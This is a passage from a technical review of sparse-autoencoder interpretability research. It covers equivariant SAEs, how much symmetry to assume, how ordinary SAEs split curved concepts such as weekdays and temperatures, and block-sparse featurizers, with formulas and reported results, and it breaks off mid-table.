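Each orbit also needs a reference orientation. Photographs of people have a natural one, but galaxies and blood cells don't. Suppose two pictures of the same shape, one a quarter-turn from the other, both serve as references, and their activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Canonical reconstruction then gives the encoder contradictory targets. The activation (0, 1) should stay unchanged when it comes from the second reference, but become (1, 0) when it comes from a turned copy of the first. If the two cases are equally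 common, the best compromise is (0.5, 0.5), which matches neither target.

To see how much this matters, Erdogan and Lucic repeated the artificial experiment with randomly chosen references and four orientations per feature. They report a slight decrease in performance and more variation between runs. With 16 features, the average cosine between atoms and true directions was between 0.83 and 0.88, depending on the loss. With 32 features, it was between 0.77 and 0.81, and probes that used only the best latent had F1 scores of just 0.29 to 0.45.

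The number of quarter-turns, p, is ambiguous for shapes that have symmetries of their own. A rectangle looks the same after a half-turn, so p = 1 and p = 3 give identical pictures. This does not harm the reconstruction if M²d = d for the rectangle's atom d, since both values of p then give the same result. However, an invariant encoder does not return p for any shape, so when the orientation of a new picture is unknown, one would have to try each power of M and keep the one that best matches the activation.

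Erdogan and Lucic also acknowledge that probes on the network's raw activations often work better than probes on the SAE. An equivariant SAE is meant instead to produce a shorter list of features to inspect, but the published experiments don't test whether people find those features easier to understand.

### Changes that the latents must not ignore

Invariance is useful only when the discarded information doesn't matter. Mirror-flipping a picture of a galaxy leaves its class unchanged, but mirror-flipping a chest X-ray swaps the left lung with the right. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, states the requirement as

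Stab(G, F) ∩ E = {e}.

Here G is the group of changes to the input and F is the encoder. Stab(G, F) contains the changes that leave the latents unchanged, E contains those that matter for the task, and e is the change that does nothing. The formula requires every change in E except e to alter the latents.

Balogh applied this idea to text. The experiments used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as a number, a negation or a typing error. For each pair, the response is the distance between the two latent vectors divided by the length of the first. Training adds a penalty for unequal responses within each type of change, measured by the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. The coefficient is 0 for equal responses and 0.25 for responses of 0.1 and 0.3.

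Responses can be equal but all tiny, so Balogh also reported the average of the weakest fifth. The penalty raised this average by 0.056 in GPT-2, 0.130 in Gemma 2 and 0.132 in Qwen 2.5, with almost no effect on reconstruction. With JumpReLU and another alternative loss, the average stayed about the same as in a standard SAE, so ordinary training goals don't seem to fix weak responses by themselves.

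It is less certain whether stronger responses make information easier to read. For negation in Qwen 2.5, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 on a standard SAE's latents and 0.91 with the penalty, compared with 1.00 on the raw activations. But on radiology sentences that differ only in "left" and "right", probes showed no clear improvement in GPT-2 or Qwen, and their confidence in the right answer fell in Gemma. These results concern edits to text, but the same check would suit an equivariant SAE. Before training, a researcher can list the distinctions that matter and remove from the group any transformation that would erase one.

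### How much symmetry to assume

Assuming a symmetry leaves less to learn, but it causes errors wherever the symmetry fails. *The Symmetry Budget* (Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) works out the best compromise for a simple problem, learning a matrix that acts on signals around a dial with d positions. Under full symmetry, shifting the input always shifts the output by the same amount, so the matrix has only d free entries. If this must hold for only k evenly spaced shifts, the matrix has d²/k free entries, and k = 1 means no symmetry.

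The true matrix in their model has a symmetric part of size 1 and an asymmetric part of size ε. With n training examples and noise of size σ, the expected squared error is approximately

δₖ² + σ²d²/(kn).

The first term is the error from assuming too much symmetry, where δₖ is the size of the part of the true matrix that doesn't fit the assumed symmetry. The second term is the error from having too few examples for the number of free entries.

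Intermediate values of k might seem a sensible hedge. But if the asymmetric part points in a random direction, then on average

δₖ² = ε² · d/(d − 1) · (1 − 1/k).

Both terms are now straight-line functions of 1/k, and so is their sum. A straight line is lowest at one of its ends, so the best choice is either full symmetry or none. The two are equally good at

n* = σ²d(d − 1)/ε².

With 12 positions, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, this gives 825 examples. In simulations, the typical crossover was at 926 examples. Halving ε quadruples the number of examples for which full symmetry is the better choice. An intermediate k was never the best choice in simulations across 60 combinations of ε and n.

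Intermediate symmetry helps when the true matrix has a smaller symmetry of its own. Mohammad and colleagues built a matrix for which δₖ² was 0.129 with k = 12 but only 0.0064 with k = 4. Full symmetry was best with up to about 50 examples, k = 4 with 80 to 2,500, and no symmetry with about 5,000 or more. Small non-linear networks showed a similar crossover between full symmetry and none. The theory covers only linear maps, cyclic groups and normally distributed inputs, and does not directly cover sparse dictionaries.

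There are two reasons to build symmetry into an SAE. The first is to learn from fewer examples. This case is strongest for small scientific collections, such as the 10,000 galaxy images. It is weaker for language models, where activations are easy to generate, because the unconstrained model eventually does better with enough data unless the symmetry is exact. The second reason is to show which features are versions of each other. This reason holds however much data there is, because an ordinary SAE would still list the four orientations separately even if its reconstruction were perfect.

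A network can also leave its symmetric structure unused. In *Deconstructing equivariant representations in molecular systems*, Lee, Galkin and Miret (2024) trained a network to predict the energy of molecules, which doesn't change when a molecule rotates. Its features came in groups that transform like spherical harmonics of different degrees. When they plotted the groups separately, those of degrees 1 and 2 showed almost no structure. A network with degrees 0 to 4 had a test error of 0.22, while one of about the same size with degrees 0, 3, 4, 5 and 6 had an error of 0.01. This was one simple architecture on one task, but the result suggests checking whether the features use the symmetric structure before adding more of it.

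To choose the symmetries for an equivariant SAE, a researcher can fit M for quarter-turns and R for flips separately, compare each fit with a baseline that assumes no change, and keep only the transformations that one matrix predicts well. If half-turns fit but quarter-turns don't, the dictionary can use M² alone. It would then need two atoms instead of four for most shapes, and features that differ by a quarter-turn would remain separate.

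## How ordinary sparse autoencoders break up curved concepts

Group crosscoders and equivariant SAEs need a transformation that researchers can apply to every input. Researchers can rotate an image but have no general equivalent for sentences, so those who study dates, colours or temperatures in language models mostly use ordinary SAEs. These can reconstruct a curved concept well, but they spread it over several atoms in a way that depends on the sparsity, dictionary size and encoder.

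### Covering a circle with atoms

Suppose a concept is a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and only one latent may be active at a time. With n evenly spaced atoms, the worst error occurs halfway between two neighboring atoms, at an angle of π/n from each, where the best multiple of either atom misses the point by sin(π/n). With 12 atoms this error is 0.26, and it takes 32 atoms to bring it below 0.1. But 12 atoms leave only 2.3% of the variance unexplained, so a researcher who checks only that measure would miss the larger errors between atoms.

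If two latents can be active at once, four atoms at right angles reconstruct every point exactly. The point at 30 degrees, for example, is 0.87 times the atom (1, 0) plus 0.5 times the atom (0, 1). A ReLU encoder can compute these latents exactly.

The L1 penalty still favours more atoms. When the two nearest of n atoms reconstruct a point exactly, their latents add up to an average of

tan(π/n) / (π/n),

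which is 1.27 for four atoms, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on such a circle and found that extra latents did reduce the loss slightly. Each latent fired on its own arc, and the loss levelled off only after dozens of latents. Without the limits of an encoder, as Dorrell proves, the L1 objective favours splitting until every direction in the data has its own atom.

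### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

A real activation contains several concepts at once. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire describe this with an *additive mixture of manifolds*. An activation is a sum

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ,

where each term is a point on the manifold of one concept, and only a few of the many possible concepts are present. For "It was 30 degrees on Tuesday", one term might be a point on a temperature curve and another a point on the weekday circle. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the formula as a working assumption and do not claim that networks satisfy it.

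The number of atoms needed to represent a manifold depends on its *embedding dimension*, the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has one degree of freedom, the angle, but its embedding dimension is 2. A helix also has one degree of freedom, but its embedding dimension is 3.

Sums of this kind are a problem for dictionaries whose atoms are points, such as SpaDE's. If 12 points are enough to cover one circle, covering the sums of points from two circles takes 12 × 12 = 144 points, one for each combination. Atoms that are directions can be added together, so 24 would be enough, 12 for each circle. Bhalla and colleagues prove that when two concepts lie in perpendicular subspaces, points that cover the sums lie well away from each concept's own manifold, unless the other concept's contribution can be close to zero.

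### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold, which differ in the number of atoms and in the *couplings* between latents. A coupling is positive if two latents tend to fire together, and negative if one tends to be off when the other is on.

| | Atoms used | Active at any one point | Couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as the embedding dimension | All of them | Mostly positive |
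| Shattering | Many more | One or very few, each covering its own patch | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many more | A small subset that overlaps with those at nearby points | Mixed |

A group of atoms is classified by the average sign of its couplings over all pairs. An average near +1 indicates capture, one near −1 indicates shattering, and a value in between indicates dilution.

This definition of capture is too strict for a circle around the origin. Latents cannot be negative, so two atoms can only reach points in the wedge between them. They can capture a circle only if it lies far enough to one side of the origin to fit inside that wedge. For a circle around the origin, the four atoms at right angles are a compact solution, but opposite atoms never fire together, so the couplings are mixed.

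Bhalla and colleagues also prove a recovery theorem for a manifold with embedding dimension k. Suppose the dictionary contains k atoms that span exactly the subspace the manifold lies in, and the absolute cosine between any two dictionary atoms is below 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.33 for a circle and 0.2 for a sphere. If the SAE reconstructs the manifold's points with a small error, those k atoms alone reconstruct them with an error at most a constant factor larger.

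The proof replaces the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower search that adds one atom at a time and readjusts all the strengths after each addition. It also assumes that the dictionary already contains the right atoms, so the theorem shows what a good dictionary can do but not whether training finds one. The theorem doesn't apply to a dictionary that covers a circle with 12 atoms, because neighbouring atoms are too similar, with a cosine of 0.87.

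### A benchmark with known shapes

An earlier essay, *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, suggested training SAEs on structures that researchers already understand. Bhalla and colleagues did this with eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori (doughnuts), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each and placed all 48 shapes at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of four points, each from a different shape. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million of these activations, varying k, the number of active latents, from 3 to 25.

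To measure capture, they chose the few atoms that best fitted a shape, set all other latents to zero and checked how much of the shape's contribution remained. At low k, the SAEs shattered the shapes and reused the same atoms for unrelated ones. At intermediate k, a compact set of atoms spanned each shape. At high k, dilution occurred, with many redundant atoms firing at each point. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the work, places dilution between shattering and capture because it orders them by how much neighbouring points share atoms rather than by k.

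The best value of k depends on the measure. The capture score peaked near k = 4, while the couplings separated the shapes most clearly between k = 8 and k = 16. The second range makes more sense because the shapes have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so capturing four at once takes about ten active latents. The benchmark is easier than a real network in one respect, because its 48 shapes together span at most 126 dimensions and so fit in the 128-dimensional space without superposition.

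### Curved concepts in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues ran their test on a real model using layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained SAEs with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms on 500 million tokens of text, using five types: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch) and Matryoshka (which learns nested groups of latents). They then collected activations for nine concepts, using prompts such as "They are 40 years old" with the age varied.

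None of the SAE types captured the concepts compactly. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed more atoms per concept, the reconstruction kept improving until the number of atoms was well above the embedding dimension, then levelled off. They conclude that real SAEs dilute manifolds. For example, Goodfire reports separate latents for cold weather and extreme heat at opposite ends of the temperature curve.

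The latents divided the space around the weekday circle into roughly one region per day. TopK produced wedges and L1 produced flat cuts, consistent with each encoder's assumptions.

They also plotted *tuning curves*, a neuroscience tool that shows how strongly a unit responds to each value of a quantity. Across 199 different years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to a particular decade and others that responded to a final digit, and so fired once every ten years. On a helix that makes one turn per decade, a final-digit latent covers one side. But these latents may only be detecting which digit the last token is. Llama 3 splits numbers into pieces of up to three digits, so 1935 becomes "193" and "5", and the activations came from the last token.

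### Steering along the curve

These shapes matter more if the model uses them. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in small steps from the average for one value to the average for a neighbouring one, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the corresponding words changed smoothly.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared curved and straight paths between more distant values. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the activation with 50 successive points along either the curve or the straight line between two answers.

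Steering along the curve moved the model's preferred answer through the intermediate days in order, while steering along the straight line made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. To quantify this, they fitted another curve to the answer probabilities the model gives without intervention, and measured how far the steered probabilities strayed from it over the whole path.

| Concept | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path |
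|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Straight paths strayed 2.8 times as far on average. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the answers change in their natural order. The paths they found followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did. The approach extends to surfaces. After the model learned a 5 × 5 grid of words from its prompt, steering along one axis of the fitted surface barely changed the position on the other.

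This is good evidence that moving activations in a single straight line between distant values takes the model through unusual states. It is weaker evidence for a continuous curve, because the fitted path passes through the average activation for every intermediate day. A chain of straight segments through the same averages would presumably also produce the days in order, and it would fit the seven spokes that Gupta and colleagues found.

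### Finding the groups afterwards

An SAE's output doesn't show which latents belong to the same manifold. Grouping atoms by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, can fail because atoms that capture the same manifold may be perpendicular, like neighbours among the four atoms on the circle, and atoms that cover distant parts of a manifold may point in very different directions.

Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents fire together. They use the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets made of many small units that each point up or down. The procedure has four steps:

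1. Run the SAE on many activations and record whether each latent i is on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1).
2. Fit the probability of each on–off pattern with the formula p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ), where the first sum runs over pairs of latents.
3. Put latents with strong couplings Jᵢⱼ, positive or negative, in the same group.
4. Keep a group if a few principal components account for most of the variation in its latents, then plot the activations in the subspace that its atoms span.

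The numbers hᵢ account for how often each latent fires, so a latent that is nearly always on doesn't appear related to everything. The couplings also separate direct links from indirect ones. Suppose latents for "snow" and "ski" both tend to fire with one for "winter" but are otherwise unrelated. They will often fire together, but their coupling is zero because they are linked only through "winter".

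Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on colours, weekdays and temperature, using the three best latents for each. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated the concepts most clearly and about equally well. Cosine similarity and the correlation between latent strengths failed to separate them. The test covered only nine latents, however, and cosine similarity can work when atoms cover a circle densely, as it did for Engels and colleagues.

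The procedure recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias from a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 atoms, without using labels. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. These individual successes don't show how often the procedure finds spurious groups.

Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable". Latents that respond to several things make it harder to see which latents fire together. Capture and shattering produce clear groups because the couplings mostly have the same sign, but dilution, which is what they found in Llama, does not produce clear groups. They regard the procedure as a workaround until there are SAEs designed for manifolds.

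### Can one manifold use up the dictionary?

If a circle can always use another atom, a larger dictionary might spend its new atoms on common manifolds and never reach rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues treat this as a problem of dividing N latents among features. If feature i occurs with probability pᵢ and gets nᵢ latents, the SAE minimises

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + … = N,

where Lᵢ(n) is the loss on feature i with n latents. This assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces.

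An ordinary feature with a fixed direction and strength needs one latent, and further latents don't help. If all features are like this, the SAE learns the N commonest. For a manifold, the loss may instead fall gradually, in proportion to n^(−β). Suppose all features behave this way and the i-th commonest has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

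N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, this exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was the only manifold and β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

Whether this happens depends on the manifold's shape. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, trained SAEs had a β of about 0.05, and they could use at least 10,000 latents on the higher-dimensional spheres before the loss levelled off. When the distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, equivalent to the four atoms on the circle. Real concepts probably resemble this second case, as the weekday cone in GPT-2 does.

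The encoder probably explains this. A ReLU latent with a threshold can pick out a narrow arc of a circle of fixed radius, but at twice the radius the same threshold lets through a much wider arc, and at half the radius the latent may never fire. TopK selects latents by direction and doesn't have this limitation. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on these shapes, so their reassuring result may not apply to TopK.

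They leave open whether real SAEs are affected. In SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2, the firing frequency of latents fell as a power of rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. They interpret this as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, so α would be negative, which is on the safe side of the threshold. Latent frequencies are also an uncertain guide to feature frequencies, because covering a manifold with many latents changes how often each one fires.

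They also looked for atoms crowded together on a manifold. In one Gemma Scope SAE, the latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97 had neighbours that never fired. This counts against very dense covering but not against moderate covering, because evenly spaced atoms on a circle reach a cosine of 0.97 with their neighbours only when there are at least 26 of them.

### Does curvature explain earlier failures?

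Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts explain why retraining an SAE produces different atoms, why steering with single latents is unreliable, and why automatic descriptions of latents are often poor.

Some evidence from retraining SAEs fits this account. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs for Llama, the atoms matched only weakly, but the latents' activity on points from a single manifold matched strongly. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the random starting point. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents differed between runs but spanned largely the same subspaces.

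Other details fit less well. The unstable latents mostly responded to rare surface patterns, such as word fragments, and had little effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues also reproduced the instability without any curves. When they placed 20 fixed directions in one plane among 80 ordinary ones, the latents for those 20 directions reappeared only about 25% of the time.

The usual measure of instability wouldn't detect a rotation of the atoms around a circle. Gerasimov and colleagues count two atoms as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. If four or more atoms are evenly spaced around a circle, then after any rotation in the plane each original atom is within 45 degrees of a rotated one, so all of them count as stable. Manifolds with more dimensions could still contribute to the measured instability.

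A single straight direction can make the latents that matter most to the model differ between training runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied models in which a few very large activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. TopK doesn't penalise large latents, so different runs can reconstruct that direction from different combinations of atoms whose other components cancel. In the affected models, only 4–39.5% of the 50 most important latents reappeared in another run. Removing the direction before training raised this to 73–99.5%. Across whole dictionaries, the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the instability among ordinary latents has some other cause, which may include curved concepts.

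The evidence is less direct for the other two problems, unreliable steering and poor descriptions. Wurgaft and colleagues showed that straight paths between average activations work poorly for steering, but they didn't steer with SAE latents. The temperature example shows how a description can be accurate for one part of a curve and still miss the whole, but it doesn't show how many poor descriptions arise this way. A more direct test would compare latents on known manifolds with other latents in the same dictionary that fire about as often. It would check whether the latents on manifolds are less stable, steer less reliably and get worse descriptions.

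## Training dictionaries made of subspaces or quadratic features

Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping an ordinary SAE's latents after training is unreliable in language models. Other tools build the grouping into the dictionary, so its basic unit is a small subspace or a quadratic function instead of a single direction.

### Block-sparse featurizers

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) treats an activation as a sum of points on a few manifolds, as Bhalla and colleagues do, but also assumes that each manifold lies in a b-dimensional subspace. Explaining an activation then means finding which concepts are present and where each lies on its manifold. Only a few concepts are present at once, but the coordinates of a point on a circle need not include zeros. The paper's *block-sparse featurizer* (BSF) therefore limits the number of active blocks of atoms and leaves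 the latents inside an active block unrestricted.

They derive this rule from a probability model. Suppose each block is active with a small probability, and its latents, when active, are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball. With normally distributed noise, the most probable explanation of an activation minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active blocks).

Finding the exact minimum is too slow in general, so a BSF approximates it in one pass:

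1. Multiply the activation by each block's encoder matrix to get the block's b latents, z_g = E_g x + b_g.
2. Compute the length ‖z_g‖ of each block's list of latents.
3. Keep the k blocks with the greatest lengths and set all latents in the others to zero.
4. Multiply each remaining list by its block's atoms and add the results, x̂ = Σ D_g z_g.

Latents can be negative because there is no ReLU. Two perpendicular atoms can therefore represent every point on a circle around the origin, whereas an ordinary SAE needs at least three.

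For example, take a four-dimensional activation space in which block A contains the first two axes and block B the last two. Let the activation be

x = (0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1).

If the encoder outputs the input's coordinates unchanged, block A has latents (0.6, 0.8) and length 1, and block B has latents (0.9, 0.1) and length 0.91. With k = 1, the BSF keeps block A, even though the largest single latent is in B. The reconstruction is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.82. A TopK SAE with the same four atoms and two active latents would keep 0.9 and 0.8, one from each block. Its squared error is lower, at 0.37, but it loses the position within both planes. A BSF thus gives up some reconstruction accuracy to keep each concept's coordinates together.

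This version, with a separately learned encoder and decoder, is the *Vanilla BSF*. In the *Grassmannian BSF*, named after the mathematical space of all subspaces of a given size, the atoms in a block have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The encoder is the decoder's transpose,

z_g = γ D_gᵀx,

where γ is one learned number that corrects the overall scale. The length of z_g is then proportional to the length of the activation's projection onto the block's subspace. A third variant, the *Group Lasso BSF*, has no fixed k. It shortens every block's list by a threshold θ and drops blocks shorter than θ. With θ = 0.2, the latents (0.6, 0.8) become (0.48, 0.64), which leaves the angle unchanged.

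### How large a block should be

Fel and colleagues first tested all three variants on sums of artificial lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. For each shape, they found the block whose activity best predicted its presence and measured how much of the shape's variance that block reconstructed. The BSFs scored between 0.93 and 0.97, and a TopK SAE scored 0.53. This score inevitably favours blocks, because a single atom can explain at most half the variance of a circle.

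In the same test, MFA, an earlier method that explains each activation with one subspace or a weighted average of several, scored 0.38. Adding the subspaces' contributions instead raised its score to 0.88.

For real networks, reconstruction error cannot determine the best block size, because adding blocks, enlarging them or activating more of them always improves reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore counted the bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. The total covers the list of active blocks, their latents, the remaining error, and a share of the bits needed to send the dictionary. Listing active blocks takes far fewer bits than listing their atoms individually. With three atoms per block, identifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while identifying 30 active atoms out of 3,000 takes about 239.

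They set the required accuracy by degrading activations from the image model DINOv3 until its performance suffered. Preserving 80% of the variance left classification and segmentation almost unaffected, but depth estimation needed about 90%. At 80%, blocks of two to four atoms gave the shortest descriptions.

Fel and colleagues found that larger blocks did not use all their dimensions. They measured this with the *stable rank*, the total squared size of a block's latents divided by their squared size along the strongest direction. It is 1 for a line and 2 for a uniform circle. The average levelled off near 3, even with blocks of up to 16 atoms. This average is the typical dimension of a concept only if each block contains exactly one concept.

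### Curves, light and pretzels

Fel and colleagues ran a test on InceptionV1's curve detectors, where the answer was partly known. Separate neurons and SAE latents respond to different orientations, but a single block of 16 atoms stayed active for all of them and reconstructed the whole family as a closed curve. Splitting this curve into waves showed that the wave with one cycle per full turn accounts for 59% of its variance, the wave with two cycles for 18% and the wave with three for 12%. The two-cycle wave repeats after a half-turn, which could explain why some curve neurons respond equally to opposite orientations. Any closed curve can be split into waves, so the paper also reports a random baseline. Sun's experiments with hue suggest checking the raw pixels and an untrained network as well.

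To find blocks in DINOv3 that respond to lighting, they rendered twelve three-dimensional models with the sun in different positions and searched for blocks whose contribution varied with the sun's position in the same way for every object. One block's length followed the amount of light on the object at every height of the sun, and another tracked cast shadows. This is good evidence that the network represents lighting separately from objects. It doesn't show that lighting needs a block, because the length is one number, and a single latent might follow it too.

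They also steered SDXL, a text-to-image model. They prompted it for a pretzel and fixed the pretzel block at various points taken from real activations, which produced different kinds of pretzel. These results are visual examples, with no score or comparison with SAE steering.

### An independent check

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the Grassmannian version under favourable conditions. They placed 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes in a 128-dimensional space and added four at a time. The BSF had 256 blocks of three atoms each, or two blocks per feature, and activated four blocks at a time to match the number of features present. To make the comparison fairer to the SAE, they grouped its atoms after training, using statistics on which latents fire together.

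| Method | Features occur independently | Features are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, best grouping after training | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Each score is the share of a feature's variance recovered, averaged over features. The BSF still scored higher, and correlations that caused errors in the grouping methods did not affect it. But its advantage was much smaller over grouped atoms than over single ones, and 0.77 is well below the scores Fel and colleagues reported on their own artificial data.

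Many features were still split across several blocks. Across ten training runs, a feature needed one block, two blocks or more than eight to reach a score of 0.8, although every feature fitted into a single block in at least one run. Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not stop the splitting, and raising k made it worse. With k = 8, twice the true number of features, no feature fitted into a single block. This sensitivity to k is a practical problem because nobody knows the right k for a real network.

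Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks that shared a feature. Both blocks began to specialise in it at about the same time. Their subspaces partly overlapped at first, then became nearly perpendicular, with each covering the directions that the other missed. These blocks divided a curve's dimensions between them, whereas an ordinary SAE assigns different regions of the curve to different atoms.

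Their remedy, *Tournament Top-K*, goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one already chosen. Two blocks that share a feature can no longer be active together, so each has to learn the whole feature. This increases their overlap. Once the overlap passes a second threshold, the block with fewer wins is always skipped from then on when both are candidates. On the correlated artificial data, the share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

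They had less success with blocks of different sizes. With the usual rule, blocks of three atoms had greater lengths and displaced the smaller ones. Correcting for size favored the smaller blocks instead. The correct assignment would have had a lower loss, but features that settled in a block of the wrong size early in training stayed there. When all blocks were the same size, however, up to three unrelated linear features could end up in one block.

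Blocks can merge features in crosscoders too. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained a block crosscoder on two models at once, it often put a feature found only in one model into the same block as a feature found only in the other. An ordinary latent can't do this as easily, because the same number is used for both models. Reserving some blocks for each model made such mergers much rarer.

In DINOv3 and CLIP, another image model, most features were spread over several blocks, and Jerpelea and Ananthram had to remove many blocks together to see an effect. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, found a similar problem in DINOv3. They showed AI judges pairs of image patches that strongly activate the same block and asked whether the patches shared a specific meaning. The judges said yes for 59.9% of pairs with an ordinary BSF of 75 blocks, and for 93.4% when labelled outlines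 of objects guided the training.

Seventy-five blocks are very few for everyday photographs, so some mixing was unavoidable. In a separate comparison with 4,096 blocks, guidance lowered the explained variance from 80.4% to 76.9%, but it helped somewhat with objects whose labels Chang and Krutsylo had withheld. The best single block detected 66.1% of the images containing such an object, compared with 57.2% without guidance, at about the same rate of false alarms. Labels therefore partly remedy split concepts, but an ordinary SAE can be trained without them.

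### Why single atoms multiply

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how many atoms an ordinary SAE needs for a feature with d dimensions. Suppose the feature's possible values at distance t from the origin fill a patch of the sphere in its subspace, and the SAE may use at most k atoms for it at a time. If k is less than d and the error must never exceed ε, the number of atoms is at least

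C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k),

where C depends on d, k and the size of the patch, but not on ε. For a fixed k, the exponent grows with d, so the number can grow exponentially with the dimension. For an error of 10%, t/ε is 10. Apart from the constant, a six-dimensional feature then requires 100,000 atoms if only one can be active, 100 if two can be active and 10 if three can. If six can be active, six perpendicular atoms with signed latents reconstruct it exactly.

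The theorem does not apply to a curve that winds through six dimensions, because the curve doesn't fill a patch of the sphere. With one active atom, covering a curve of fixed length takes at most on the order of 1/ε atoms, however many dimensions the curve passes through. The exponential bound is therefore more relevant to features that vary in many ways at once than to weekdays or years.

Dalili and Mahdavi ran an artificial test in which each activation contained four features. With 64 active latents, a TopK SAE used about 32 atoms for each 16-dimensional feature, or two per dimension. With 32 active latents, it used about 647 atoms per feature and explained only 47% of the variance of these features. It used about eight atoms for each four-dimensional feature in both cases.

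They also prove that the L1 objective rewards unnecessary atoms. Take a feature that fills a circle of radius 1, a dictionary with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the loss

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂|), with λ = 0.1.

For the point (0.71, 0.71), the best latents are 0.61 and 0.61. The penalty makes each of them 0.1 too small, so the error is (0.1, 0.1) and the loss is 0.131. If the dictionary also contains the diagonal atom (0.71, 0.71), using it lowers the loss, because its dot product with the error is 0.14, which is more than the penalty rate of 0.1. With this atom alone, the best latent is 0.9 and the loss is 0.095.

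The same happens in any number of dimensions. If λ is small enough, adding any other direction within the feature's subspace lowers the average loss, even though the original atoms already span the subspace. This fits Dorrell's result that the L1 objective favours splitting. The proof assumes that the latents are optimal for each activation, and it doesn't cover TopK, which has no L1 penalty.

### Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders

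The method that Dalili and Mahdavi propose, called SASA, selects blocks by length in the same way as the Vanilla BSF. Its main addition is a penalty on each block's rank,

λ(‖D₁E₁‖\* + ‖D₂E₂‖\* + …),

where ‖·‖\* is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. The penalty therefore charges a block for every direction it uses, and a block with spare atoms can shrink to the size of its feature.

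Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this works in a simple case. They assume that the data contain one feature spread evenly over a full sphere, that only one block may be active, and that the penalty is not too strong. Every optimal solution then uses a single block that spans the feature's subspace. The theorem doesn't cover multiple features, and it doesn't show that training reaches the optimum. The split features that Jerpelea and Ananthram found are a reason for caution on both points.

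In practice, the penalty only partly adjusted block sizes to match the features. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on artificial features with one to eight dimensions, using blocks of ten atoms. They measured a block's size as the number of directions needed to capture 90% of its total squared strength. For one-dimensional features, the penalty lowered this number from 7.1 to 4.2, which was still much too large. For eight-dimensional features, it stayed close to 8.

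The main experiment used GPT-2. SASA had 4,096 blocks of six atoms, with 20 blocks active. Three types of ordinary SAE had the same number of atoms and 120 active latents. For each measure, the table gives the best result among the ordinary SAEs.

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
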